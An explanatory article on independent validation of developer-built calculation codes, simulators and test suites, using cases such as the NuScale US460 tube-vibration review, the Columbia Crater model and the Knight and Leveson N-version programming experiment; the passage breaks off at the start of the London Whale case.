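# Independent validation of calculation codes, simulators and test suites built by developers

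## What developers' evaluation tools are and why others check them

Independent validation is the checking of an evaluation tool by people who did not build it. An evaluation tool is any calculation code, simulator or test suite whose results someone uses to judge whether a product is safe or acceptable. Developers, the organisations that build or sell the products, often write these tools themselves, including for reactors, aircraft, vehicles, financial products and AI models. Regulators depend on the results because nobody can break a reactor's main pipe or crash a market as a test.

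A reactor review that ended in May 2025 depended on a typical decision of this kind. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, had asked for US approval of the US460, a small reactor with its steam generators inside the reactor vessel. A steam generator is a bundle of thin metal tubes. In this design, hot radioactive water flows around the outside of the tubes and clean water boils inside them, so a leaking tube lets the two mix. Flow across a bundle can also shake the tubes. Above a critical speed, it adds more energy to their motion than they can lose, so the vibration grows very fast. Engineers call this fluid elastic instability. One form of it first appeared in an operating steam generator in 2012, at San Onofre in California, according to EPRI Journal (2018), a magazine of the power industry's research institute.

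NuScale calculated that its tubes would stay below the critical speed at full power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which licenses reactors, had to decide whether to believe the calculation. The standard formula is short:

$$\frac{U_c}{fD} = C\left(\frac{2\pi\zeta m}{\rho D^2}\right)^{a}$$

$U_c$ is the critical speed, $f$ is the frequency at which a tube naturally vibrates, $D$ is its diameter, $m$ is its mass per metre, $\rho$ is the density of the water, and $\zeta$ is the damping, a measure of how quickly a vibrating tube comes to rest. Engineers fit the constants $C$ and $a$, called the Connors constants, to experiments.

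The NRC's staff accepted the method, which follows the engineering code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), but objected to NuScale's inputs. NuScale had assumed 1.5 percent damping, where the traditional value is 1.0, and constants of $C = 1.9$ and $a = 0.05$, where ASME recommends 2.4 and 0.50. If the term in brackets is 0.1 (an illustrative value), NuScale's constants give a critical speed more than twice as high as ASME's do. The staff estimated that with the traditional damping value and ASME's constants, the steam generator would have no margin at full power.

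The NRC staff therefore wanted a measurement. In the summer and autumn of 2024, the tubes were tested in TF-3, a rig at the Italian laboratory SIET, at up to 250 percent of full-power flow. Vibration rose gradually with the flow, as it does in ordinary turbulence, and showed no instability. The staff accepted the design, and the NRC approved it on 29 May 2025, a day after the staff's final evaluation, according to the American Public Power Association.

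NuScale's conclusion was right, but its calculation was weak evidence for it. For vortex shedding, in which eddies peel off a tube in a regular rhythm, NuScale's calculation erred in the other direction. It gave the lowest tubes a negative margin, which the staff agreed came from an unrealistically harsh assumption about the rhythm.

### Three kinds of tool

A calculation code solves equations that describe the product. The best-known examples in the nuclear industry calculate the flow and temperature of the cooling water after a pipe breaks. NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* explains that reviewers use the results to check limits such as the 2200°F (about 1200°C) that US rules allow for the metal cladding around the fuel. The calculated quantity compared with a limit is called the figure of merit, and the difference between its worst calculated value and the limit is the safety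 margin.

A simulator runs a model through time, often with a person or real equipment interacting with it. An air force might have pilots fly a new fighter in a simulator against air defences that no test range can reproduce. The US Department of Defense relies on such results enough that it issued a manual in December 2024, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, on checking the simulations used in its operational and live-fire tests.

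A test suite is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An AI company might ask a new model several hundred questions about growing dangerous viruses and treat a low score as evidence that the model could not help an amateur grow one. The test harness is the software that runs the questions and scores the answers, and a bug in it can change the result as much as a badly written question can. Unlike a calculation code, a test suite runs the actual product, but it remains doubtful whether the tasks resemble the danger.

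Developers build these tools partly because their engineers use the same calculations to choose a design, often years before a regulator sees it. They also hold the drawings and material data, employ the people who know the product best, and have the budget for testing. The steam generator work for the US460 alone used three SIET rigs, and Power Magazine lists tests of the whole system at another facility named after NuScale. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes outside evaluation as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access, with the ability to do it rigorously concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations.

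A regulator can write its own tools, as the NRC has done for decades. It has TRACE for cooling-system accidents, FAST for fuel, SCALE for nuclear reactions and MELCOR for core melts. But the NRC still needs the industry's help, and is asking fuel vendors, among others, for material data to model new kinds of fuel.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Suppose a short program uses the school formula, $h = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, to calculate how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres. It returns 2.02 seconds, and calculating by hand gives the same result as the program at every height. But a table-tennis ball takes about 2.9 seconds to fall 20 metres, because air drag, which the formula leaves out, keeps its speed below 9 metres per second. The program correctly solves an equation that is wrong for this ball.

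Comparing the program's results with a hand calculation is verification, and comparing them with the tower itself is validation. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, described the difference as "solving the equations right" against "solving the right equations". Not every tool has equations, so the DoD's instruction on simulations defines verification more broadly, as checking whether the tool accurately represents the developer's own description and specifications (DoD, 2024). This also fits a test suite, whose specification might be that each question has one correct answer and the harness scores it correctly.

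Accreditation is the official decision that a tool may be used for a stated purpose. The purpose is part of the decision. For a solid steel ball of the same size, the school formula is off by less than 1 percent over 20 metres, so a building-site safety officer could sensibly accredit the program for dropped steel bolts and refuse it for sheets of foam. The intended use also determines how accurate the tool has to be, a point that the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) makes central to validation. (The Council is a scientific advisory body and has no connection with the reactor regulator that shares its initials.)

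Both checks get harder with real tools. The equations of a reactor accident cannot be solved by hand, so there is often no exact answer to compare with. Testers can instead use the method of manufactured solutions. The tester makes up an answer, puts it into the equations, and works out what extra terms would make that answer exactly true. The tester then runs the code on the altered equations to see whether it reproduces the made-up answer. The National Research Council notes that such problems become harder to construct as models grow more complex, and that no number of passed tests can prove a code free of errors.

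A tool can pass a validation test by giving the right answer for the wrong reason. If the programmer mistypes gravity as 4.7 instead of 9.8, the falling-ball program returns 2.9 seconds for the 20-metre drop, which is correct for the table-tennis ball, because the typing error offsets the program's neglect of air resistance. From 5 metres, the same program gives about 1.5 seconds, but the ball takes 1.1. A single successful comparison is weak evidence, and a hand calculation would have caught the typing error at once.

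### Who takes part and what they can see

The developer sees everything: the source code, the inputs, the test data and the versions that it abandoned.

The operator is the company that will run the product, such as a power utility or an airline. It relies largely on what the developer agrees to share about the tool, yet it can carry the legal duty. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the licensee, normally the operator, to present a validation report for each code that supports its safety case. ONR's 2024 guide for inspectors, *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods*, adds that the licensee's analysts should understand the codes and not treat them as "black boxes". A US utility that builds a US460 will likewise have to submit vibration test procedures to the NRC, and later the results from the first reactor's start-up.

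The regulator can usually see whatever it asks for, but it has to know what to ask for. During the US460 review, NRC staff audited NuScale's internal documents, sent the company written questions and went to Italy to watch the tubes being tested. The public sees much less. NuScale sent the NRC two versions of its vibration measurement plan, a complete one that it asked the agency to withhold and one for publication. In the public copy of its vibration analysis, NuScale (2022) blanked out its Connors constants. The NRC's staff later printed the constants in their own evaluation but blanked out the margins.

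For US reactors, a public expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, must also report on the safety parts of each application. The transcript of its meeting on the vibration analysis for NuScale's US460 reactor is public and opens with a check of the members' conflicts of interest. The panel works mostly from the developer's documents and briefings by the regulator's staff, so it is better at noticing a missing argument than at finding a wrong line of code. For instance, in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), the panel noted that a calculated margin against the reactor restarting itself during long cooling was small. NuScale had answered that its assumptions were cautious. The panel accepted the staff's conclusion that the reactor would stay shut down, and recommended that NuScale quantify how cautious those assumptions were.

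Hired reviewers, who work under contract for the regulator or the developer, see what the contract allows. In AI this has been very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and even this is at the developer's discretion. They rarely, if ever, see the training data or the model's internals. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most have also had no access to the developers' live internal systems. But in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, piloted the first assessment from inside a developer. Illinois now requires large AI developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. That audit covers compliance with the state's law, not whether a particular test suite measures what it should.

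### Errors that the design and the tool share

Access alone does not solve the hardest problem, which is that a developer's tool can repeat the mistakes made in the design. Suppose a company's engineers believe that their tubes have 1.5 percent damping when the true figure is 1.0 percent. They choose the tube spacing and flow speed so that the calculated critical speed is 20 percent above the flow speed at full power. They then use the same damping figure in their evaluation tool, which therefore also calculates a 20 percent margin. With ASME's exponent, however, the mistaken figure raises the calculated critical speed by 22 percent, so the real tubes become unstable just below full power.

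Verification does not detect the error here because the code solves its equation correctly. A finer calculation would give the same false margin to more decimal places. The design passes the tool's check because the product and the tool contain the same error.

Searching for a good design probably makes this worse. Engineers compare many candidates and keep the ones that score well. Some score well only because the tool overrates them, so the tool is more likely to overrate the final design than one picked at random. AI developers can have the same problem without using any equations. If nobody at the company has thought of a particular misuse, neither the training nor the test suite will cover it, and the model will pass.

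Mathematicians call a closely related mistake the "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, one works backwards from measurements to their cause, for example from echoes to the shape of the object that produced them. Researchers can test a method for doing this on artificial echoes, but if they use the same theory to generate the echoes and to interpret them, the method is almost guaranteed to succeed. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) discusses this practice, which Colton and Kress had called trivial and advised others to avoid.

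Finding an error in a developer's assumptions takes information that does not depend on those assumptions. Tests on the TF-3 rig supplied some by measuring damping of about 1 percent, whereas NuScale had assumed 1.5 percent. But an experiment can also share an error with the design. If the rig had held its tubes loosely, their rattling would have added damping that the reactor's tightly held tubes lack, and the instability might never have appeared. The staff therefore checked for signs of loose connections before trusting the result, and found none.

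A second calculation helps if it is independent of the first. ONR wants the comparison method to be developed independently and to differ enough in its physics or numerical methods to make the comparison worthwhile. Outsiders can also share the industry's assumptions. The NRC's staff took their constants from the engineering code used across the industry, and their estimate of no margin proved too pessimistic. The estimate was still useful because the disagreement showed where a measurement was needed.

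A check that can catch such errors usually follows the steps below, in order. For simulators and AI test suites, the fourth and fifth steps differ because a trusted reference is harder to find.

1. Define what the tool will be used for.
2. Make the reviewer independent of the developer.
3. Review the documents and the source code.
4. Test the tool against experiments, including some that its builders did not use.
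5. Repeat the calculation with a second code.
6. Check again after approval, as the product, the tool and the evidence change.

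## Defining what the tool will be used for

As a first step, before anyone runs the tool, the developer writes down the exact question it will help to answer, the figure of merit it will calculate and the limit that applies to that figure. The reviewer then decides whether these are the right ones. Nobody can choose relevant experiments for the tool until its intended use is clear.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on this for medical devices in November 2023 and explained it in a January 2024 webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The agency asks for two statements, the question of interest and the context of use. The question of interest must be a narrow question about the real world, and "is the device safe?" is too broad. For a metal implant, FDA suggests asking whether it resists fatigue fracture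 under the worst expected radial loading. The context of use is the model's role in answering the question: what it represents, where its inputs come from, which outputs count, and whether bench, animal or clinical tests will also inform the answer. For the implant, engineers might combine calculated stresses with fatigue tests on real samples to estimate a safety factor.

For a reactor code, the statement might be "calculate the peak cladding temperature after a break of up to 10 centimetres in a cold-water pipe of this reactor, starting from full power, for comparison with 1200°C". Each phrase rules out some uses. The size limit, for example, excludes much larger breaks, because they would drain the vessel far faster and different processes would control the temperature. ONR expects a validation report to name the dominant processes for each method, because a method often stops being applicable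 when other processes take over.

The accuracy a code needs depends on how close its result is to the limit. An error of 100°C does not matter if the code calculates 700°C, but at 1150°C it could hide a core that exceeds the limit.

### Ranking the phenomena

A reactor accident involves dozens of physical processes, and no budget covers a careful test of each. Nuclear engineers therefore draw up a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT. (The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) requires a structured ranking and accepts rougher models for low-ranked phenomena.)

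A panel of specialists first lists every physical process that could occur during the accident, usually one phase and one component at a time. They rank each process by its effect on the figure of merit. The ranking holds only for that figure. For example, heat soaking into the concrete of the containment building strongly affects the pressure in the building but hardly affects the fuel temperature. The panel then separately rates how well scientists understand each process. For each one that is both important and poorly understood, the panel specifies a validation experiment and the range of conditions it must cover.

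Suppose a code calculates a peak cladding temperature of 950°C, which leaves a margin of 250°C. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that the temperature rises in proportion to the error.

| Phenomenon | Rise in peak temperature if the code is 10% wrong | How wrong the code could be | Possible rise | What the reviewer asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from radioactive decay in the fuel | 60°C (high) | 5% (well known) | 30°C | Use of published decay data |
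| Flow out of the break | 40°C (high) | 15% (partly known) | 60°C | Comparison with existing tests at the same pressures |
| Cooling of the hot rods by steam and droplets | 50°C (high) | 40% (poorly known) | 200°C | New tests on a heated bundle of rods, over the full range of pressure and flow |
| Heat passing from the fuel pellets to the cladding | 15°C (medium) | 20% (partly known) | 30°C | Comparison with existing fuel tests |
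| Heat lost through the vessel wall | 1°C (low) | 50% (poorly known) | 5°C | Nothing, since a rough model will do |

If every error in the table went the wrong way at once, the peak temperature would rise by 325°C and exceed the limit. Tests that cut the uncertainty about steam cooling from 40 to 20 percent would reduce that rise to 225°C, which is within the margin. A reviewer would gain little by starting with decay heat because it has the largest effect, or with the vessel wall because it is the least understood. Even a perfect model of the vessel wall would lower the rise by only 5°C.

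Real panels rarely have such numbers at the start. They vote high, medium or low, and the numbers come later from runs of the code.

### How deep the check should go

The ranking shows where to look, but it leaves open how hard to look. For medical devices, the usual answer comes from V&V 40, a standard that ASME published in 2018 and that the FDA's guidance builds on. Its central idea is model risk, the possibility that the tool's results lead to a wrong decision which then does harm. The name is a little misleading, because the rating does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong. It has two components:

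- Model influence is how much the decision rests on the tool compared with other evidence. If animal tests will also bear on the question, influence might be low. If the simulation is the only evidence, it is high.
- Decision consequence is what happens, typically to a patient, if the question of interest gets the wrong answer. FDA wants developers to consider both how severe the harm would be and how probable it is.

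The developer rates each one low, medium or high and reads the overall risk off a grid. That risk sets the rigour of each part of the validation. For example, a bench test could use one physical sample, several, or enough for proper statistics, and medium risk would justify using several. When a risk falls between two levels, the FDA rounds up by default, although a developer can argue for something else. Brent Craven, an FDA science adviser, said in the webinar that V&V 40 has no method for calculating a final credibility value, and that the answer often depends on a justification.

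The FDA procedure has nine steps. The first three are to define the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. The developer then plans the evidence, sets the level of rigour for each part of it, and argues in advance that the plan would be adequate. The last three steps are doing the work, judging whether the results are adequate, and writing the report. FDA encourages developers to bring in the plan for comment before carrying it out. I expect these early meetings to matter more than the grid, since a developer who rates its own model risk has an obvious reason to rate it low, and a meeting lets the agency object before anyone has results to defend.

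FDA's guidance also widened the kinds of evidence that count. V&V 40 was written for models that developers can validate with controlled bench experiments. These suit a model of an implant heating up in an MRI scanner, but not a model of a living patient. FDA therefore lists eight categories of evidence, including comparison with animal or clinical data and comparison of many simulated patients with a real population. An FDA reviewer said that simulation alone could in theory support a high-risk device, but that this would be quite challenging in practice because model influence would be at its maximum.

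Nuclear regulators scale their effort similarly. For accident sequences with a frequency of about one in ten million per year, ONR considers it reasonable to account for only the most significant uncertain inputs.

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers only models built from physical or biological principles, not machine learning. In January 2025 the agency issued a draft guidance on AI in drug development, which rates AI models on the same two axes, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

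### A worked case: simulated patients on a ventilator

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone. Weaning is the gradual removal of that support, and some ventilators automate it. In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) applied the FDA and ASME approach to a computer model of a patient attached to such a ventilator. Developers could use the model to try out weaning software on simulated patients before testing it on animals or people. The weaning software in this hypothetical case follows public descriptions of SmartCare/PS, a commercial system made by Dräger.

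The researchers started with questions about the software, such as whether it keeps the size of each breath, the breathing rate and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air within set ranges. From these they derived the question of whether the model represents the same quantities credibly enough to support a simulated trial. The context of use is preclinical evaluation of automated ventilator functions for adults and excludes any use in patient care.

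The paper rated model influence as medium, because bench, animal and clinical evidence would also count, and decision consequence as low, because alarms, clinicians and later validation would prevent harm. The result was medium-low risk. A reviewer should question the consequence rating, because it counts the later tests again after they have already lowered the influence rating. FDA's method counts other evidence under influence, and judges consequence by assuming that the question has been answered wrongly even with all the evidence in. Alarms and clinicians are still fair reasons for a lower consequence rating. If the decision is whether the software is safe for patients, as part of the paper suggests, "low" is hard to defend.

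Hennigs and colleagues ranked the model's inputs by varying them together and measuring how strongly each one affected the outputs, instead of using a panel's votes. Breath size hardly varied, and most of its variation came from the stiffness of the lungs and chest wall. Exhaled carbon dioxide varied much more, so the model needs more careful data on the blood flow through the lungs and the share of air that never meets blood.

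The team then ran nine tests. A result passed if it lay within a 90 percent confidence interval of the comparison data or had an average error of at most 10 percent. Where neither criterion applied, the team accepted a well-reasoned justification, which is generous. The most demanding test used recordings from four real patients. The researchers fitted the model to one part of each recording, kept the fitted values fixed, and predicted a later part. The predictions accounted for 81 to 98 percent of the variation in lung volume.

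On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good), the evidence averaged 2.15. The test on the four patients scored lowest, at 1.58. A review of whether the model's equations and behaviour were plausible, based on published literature and expert opinion, scored highest, at 3.29. Hennigs and colleagues concluded that the model is fit for its medium-low-risk purpose but would need more patients and outside validation for anything riskier. They had made basic verification checks but had not done a structured code review or tested whether smaller time steps change the results. They write that this work must be done before any regulatory submission, so their conclusion that the model is fit for purpose is provisional until then.

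### Columbia and the Crater model

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks, until the planned landing, to work out what it had done. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they turned to Crater, a Boeing tool that calculates how deep a piece of debris digs into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside:

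$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, $L$ and $d$ are the length and diameter of the debris, $\rho_P$ is its density, and $V$ is the part of its speed directed into the tile. $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers wrote the original formula in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for the pits left by tiny meteoroids, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985.

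Crater had a clear context of use, which was to judge on launch day whether small debris, such as ice from the tank, threatened the tiles. Its builders had calibrated it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), fired at single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces, because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. Within the tested range, Crater predicted more damage than the tests showed, so engineers called it conservative.

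The larger of the Boeing analysts' two estimates of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The board's own best estimate was about 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres), still 400 times that of the test piece. Among the formula's inputs, the board listed the foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio as within Crater's limits. Only the diameter was outside them, at 6 inches against a maximum of 2. For pieces of the same shape, density and speed, the formula makes depth proportional to diameter, and no test had shown that this holds for a piece so large.

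Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium frame underneath to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted the result because Crater had overpredicted damage in the calibration tests and because its formula leaves out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The first reason fails because a tool that overpredicts damage from small debris may not do so for large debris. The formula did leave out the dense layer, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a block that size. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the team had assumed it would "without theoretical or experimental validation".

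The team treated the wing's leading edge, which consists of panels of reinforced carbon, in much the same way. A separate formula, calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice, indicated that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but no one analyzed the panels further.

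The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, who had run or overseen such analyses until that mission. On 24 January, the team told a packed briefing that Crater was being used far outside its test data. An hour later, a manager summarised the findings aloud to the mission's leaders, without the charts. He called Crater the team's "official evaluation tool" and mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit, but did not say that the strike was far outside Crater's test data. The leaders asked no technical questions.

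Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. That July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg block of foam at a leading-edge panel from another shuttle, at 237 metres per second. It punched a hole about 40 centimetres square, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board concluded that foam had breached the leading edge and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging such damage. Crater's alarming figure for the tiles did not forecast the accident, since the fatal hole was in a carbon panel. The figure came from outside the tool's range, so the analysts had no basis for trusting or discounting it.

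At this step, someone has to state in writing whether the new case lies inside the validated range. Few cases match the test data in every respect, so "inside" has to mean that the same processes dominate and each important quantity falls within the tested values. The analyst running the tool will often notice a mismatch first, but the answer should come from someone who knows the calibration data well and has no stake in the result. At Boeing, the Huntington Beach engineers could at least have supplied that knowledge of the data. Whoever makes the decision should then have to sign for it, because a warning given at a briefing can be lost within an hour.

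If the case is outside the range, the result should count neither for nor against safety until someone gets better evidence. The shuttle engineers knew they needed pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA staff and contractors asked for them three times, and managers turned the requests down. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* includes the board's finding that managers required engineers to prove the strike was dangerous instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

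### What the ranking can miss

This relies on experts knowing which phenomena matter. In 1984, engineers tested the Space Shuttle's leading-edge panels with ice because they considered ice the only realistic threat. A ranking of phenomena made then would have left out foam, and a reviewer who followed it would have had no reason to object. Similarly, the designers of the San Onofre steam generators did not guard against in-plane vibration, which wore out the tubes.

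The invented reactor table has no row for the reaction between steam and the zirconium in the cladding, which gives off enough heat to matter above roughly 1000°C. If steam cooling were 40 percent worse than calculated, the cladding would reach 1150°C by the table's arithmetic, and the reaction would heat it further. The table's estimate of 200°C is therefore too low, and a reader could not tell this from the table.

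One remedy is to have people from outside the developer, preferably with experience of other designs, rank the phenomena separately before they discuss them. Disagreements are worth recording, because an item that one specialist ranks high and four rank low may deserve a cheap test. This helps when somebody in the field knows of the problem, but does little when the whole field shares the same mistaken belief, as NASA's engineers and managers largely did about foam.

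Sensitivity studies, in which analysts vary the inputs and see how the figure of merit changes, rely less on opinion. ONR wants them to show that there are no cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions causes a sudden large change in the result. In the reactor example, a study that ran the code up to 1150°C would reveal the zirconium reaction, if the code includes it.

But the ranking from such a study holds only for the conditions tested. In the ventilator model, the body's sensitivity to oxygen had almost no influence, but Hennigs and colleagues point out that they tested this at normal oxygen levels. Their context of use includes patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, whose blood is often short of oxygen. Ventilators supply extra oxygen, so the low rank may still be right for these patients, but the study did not test it at low oxygen levels.

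A sensitivity study also cannot vary something that the code leaves out. An integral-effects test, an experiment in which the important processes interact, is more likely to reveal a missing phenomenon, because the phenomenon can occur in the hardware whether or not anyone listed it.

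## Making the reviewer independent

Someone other than the developer now has to judge whether the tool suits the use the developer wrote down. That person can work for a different company and still depend on the developer for information, instructions or money.

Software engineers have a standard vocabulary for reviewer independence, which comes from Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) Standard 1012 on verification and validation. An annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial independence. The current edition, IEEE (2025), appeared in August 2025.

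### What each kind of independence requires

Technically independent reviewers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test and analysis tools. IEEE accepts shared tools where a second version would cost too much, as it often would for a simulator. The Pentagon built its own simulator for the F-35 fighter, but few customers do this. Reviewers who share a tool must test it for errors that could hide errors in the product. A useful check is what the reviewer has worked out without the developer's model, inputs or tools. A reviewer learns very little by rerunning the developer's input file and getting the same answer.

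Managerial independence means the reviewers belong to an organisation separate from both the builders and the managers of the programme. They choose which parts to examine and by what methods, and they send their findings to the builders and the programme managers at the same time, without anyone's prior approval. This kind of independence depends on who could stop the reviewers from examining something or reporting it.

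Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the review budget. IEEE worries that a project in trouble will divert the reviewers' money to its own problems. Who can cut the budget once the review has begun therefore matters more than where the money comes from. Companies that apply for a US reactor licence pay the NRC by the hour for the review, but they can neither choose the reviewers nor limit the hours.

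A review can be independent in one respect but not another. In the early 1990s, a committee of the US National Academies examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. But the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* notes that part of the office's money for this work came from the Shuttle programme, which could in principle have reduced it.

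### Who can do the review

| Arrangement | Cost | Access | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own staff | High, because the agency has to keep specialists and codes between applications | Nearly everything, if the staff know what to ask for | Few people for many applications, who may share the industry's assumptions |
| A reviewer paid by the developer | Low for the public, and open to negotiation | Whatever the contract allows | The developer influences the scope, the schedule and the choice of firm |
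| A separate unit inside the user's organisation | Moderate, since the staff already know the systems | Good for in-house tools, often poor for purchased ones | Pressure from colleagues, and the same tools and habits |
| A publicly funded body, such as NASA's IV&V programme | Substantial, but spread over many projects | Broad access to a project's documents and code | It can cover only some projects, and only parts of those |
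| A standing expert panel | Low, because members work part-time | Documents, briefings and hearings | Members rarely rerun a calculation or read code |

The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its reviewers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. It also believed that simply having a capable review team present made developers more careful. On its Trident submarine programme, the Navy separated development from review by having one of its laboratories write the software and another check it.

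Reviewers inside the developer's company know the system and work fast, but IEEE rates their technical, managerial and financial independence as only conditional. They may use the same assumptions and tools that hid an error from the developers, and their colleagues control the budget.

The sources disagree about how independent reviewers are when one main contractor manages both the development and the review, which is a common arrangement. IEEE rates the review's financial independence as rigorous because the contractor sets aside a separate budget for it. The National Academies committee considered the reviewers' independence incomplete because the same organisation funded and directed both them and the developers. The committee's view is safer, because a separate budget protects reviewers only if the contractor cannot shrink it.

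NASA later set up a dedicated IV&V programme in West Virginia. Its reviewers first rank the software's required functions by risk, then concentrate on the riskiest. According to NASA's software handbook, the programme's experience includes problems discovered well into operations on the Shuttle and the International Space Station, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. The handbook makes a case for the programme, so its account is evidence that new reviewers find problems, but not a measure of how many they find.

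Some expert panels without close access to the code rely on others to examine it. Florida's hurricane-model commission, for example, sends hired specialists to a modelling company's offices. This arrangement makes sense because the panel's members have little to lose by objecting, and the specialists have time to look closely.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

When a reviewer who passes all three tests writes a second program from scratch, agreement between the two programs is strong evidence only if separate teams seldom make the same mistake. Some engineers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed this when they proposed N-version programming, in which several separately written versions of safety-critical software run side by side and the system takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 already used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps.

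Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checked fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

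The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions only by email so that nobody picked up hints in conversation. They accepted a program into the experiment once it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

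Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have implied only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Versions 8 and 20 show how badly shared failures can mislead a reviewer. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If the failures had been unrelated, the two versions would probably not have failed on any of the same inputs, but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on. Someone who used version 20 to check version 8 could have noticed a problem on those inputs only if the two wrong answers happened to differ. On the other 613 inputs where version 20 failed, version 8 was correct, so the comparison would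 have exposed version 20's errors and made version 8 look better than it was.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

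A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), traced the failures to their causes. Sometimes programmers had made equivalent logical errors because parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases gave trouble in several parts of the solution. Choosing a second team from a different employer, or even a different continent, therefore does not guarantee different errors, since both teams face the same difficult parts of the problem with much the same training.

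Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom work, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had never tested their own programs for independence. They also cited a NASA-led team that ran the test on twenty programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence. A fairer objection is that students' programs of up to about a thousand lines may not represent industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they studied.

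A second version still helps. When three of the students' programs voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs to about 40, though it would have fallen to about 1 if the programs had failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 48 programs written by AI agents, with 429 shared failures against an expected 115 but a clear gain from voting.

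A reviewer who wants the extra protection therefore has to deliberately approach the problem differently from the developer, for instance by using another method or starting from a different statement of the problem. More testing may not be enough. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the shared faults. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

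### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a separate unit, the Model Review Group, for checking its models. In January 2012 the bank adopted a new value-at-risk model for its Chief Investment Office, which held a huge position in credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were large enough to move the market.

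Value at risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If it is 100 million dollars at the 95 percent level, losses should exceed that amount on about one day in twenty. Banks set limits on the figure, so a model that gives lower values lets traders hold larger positions.

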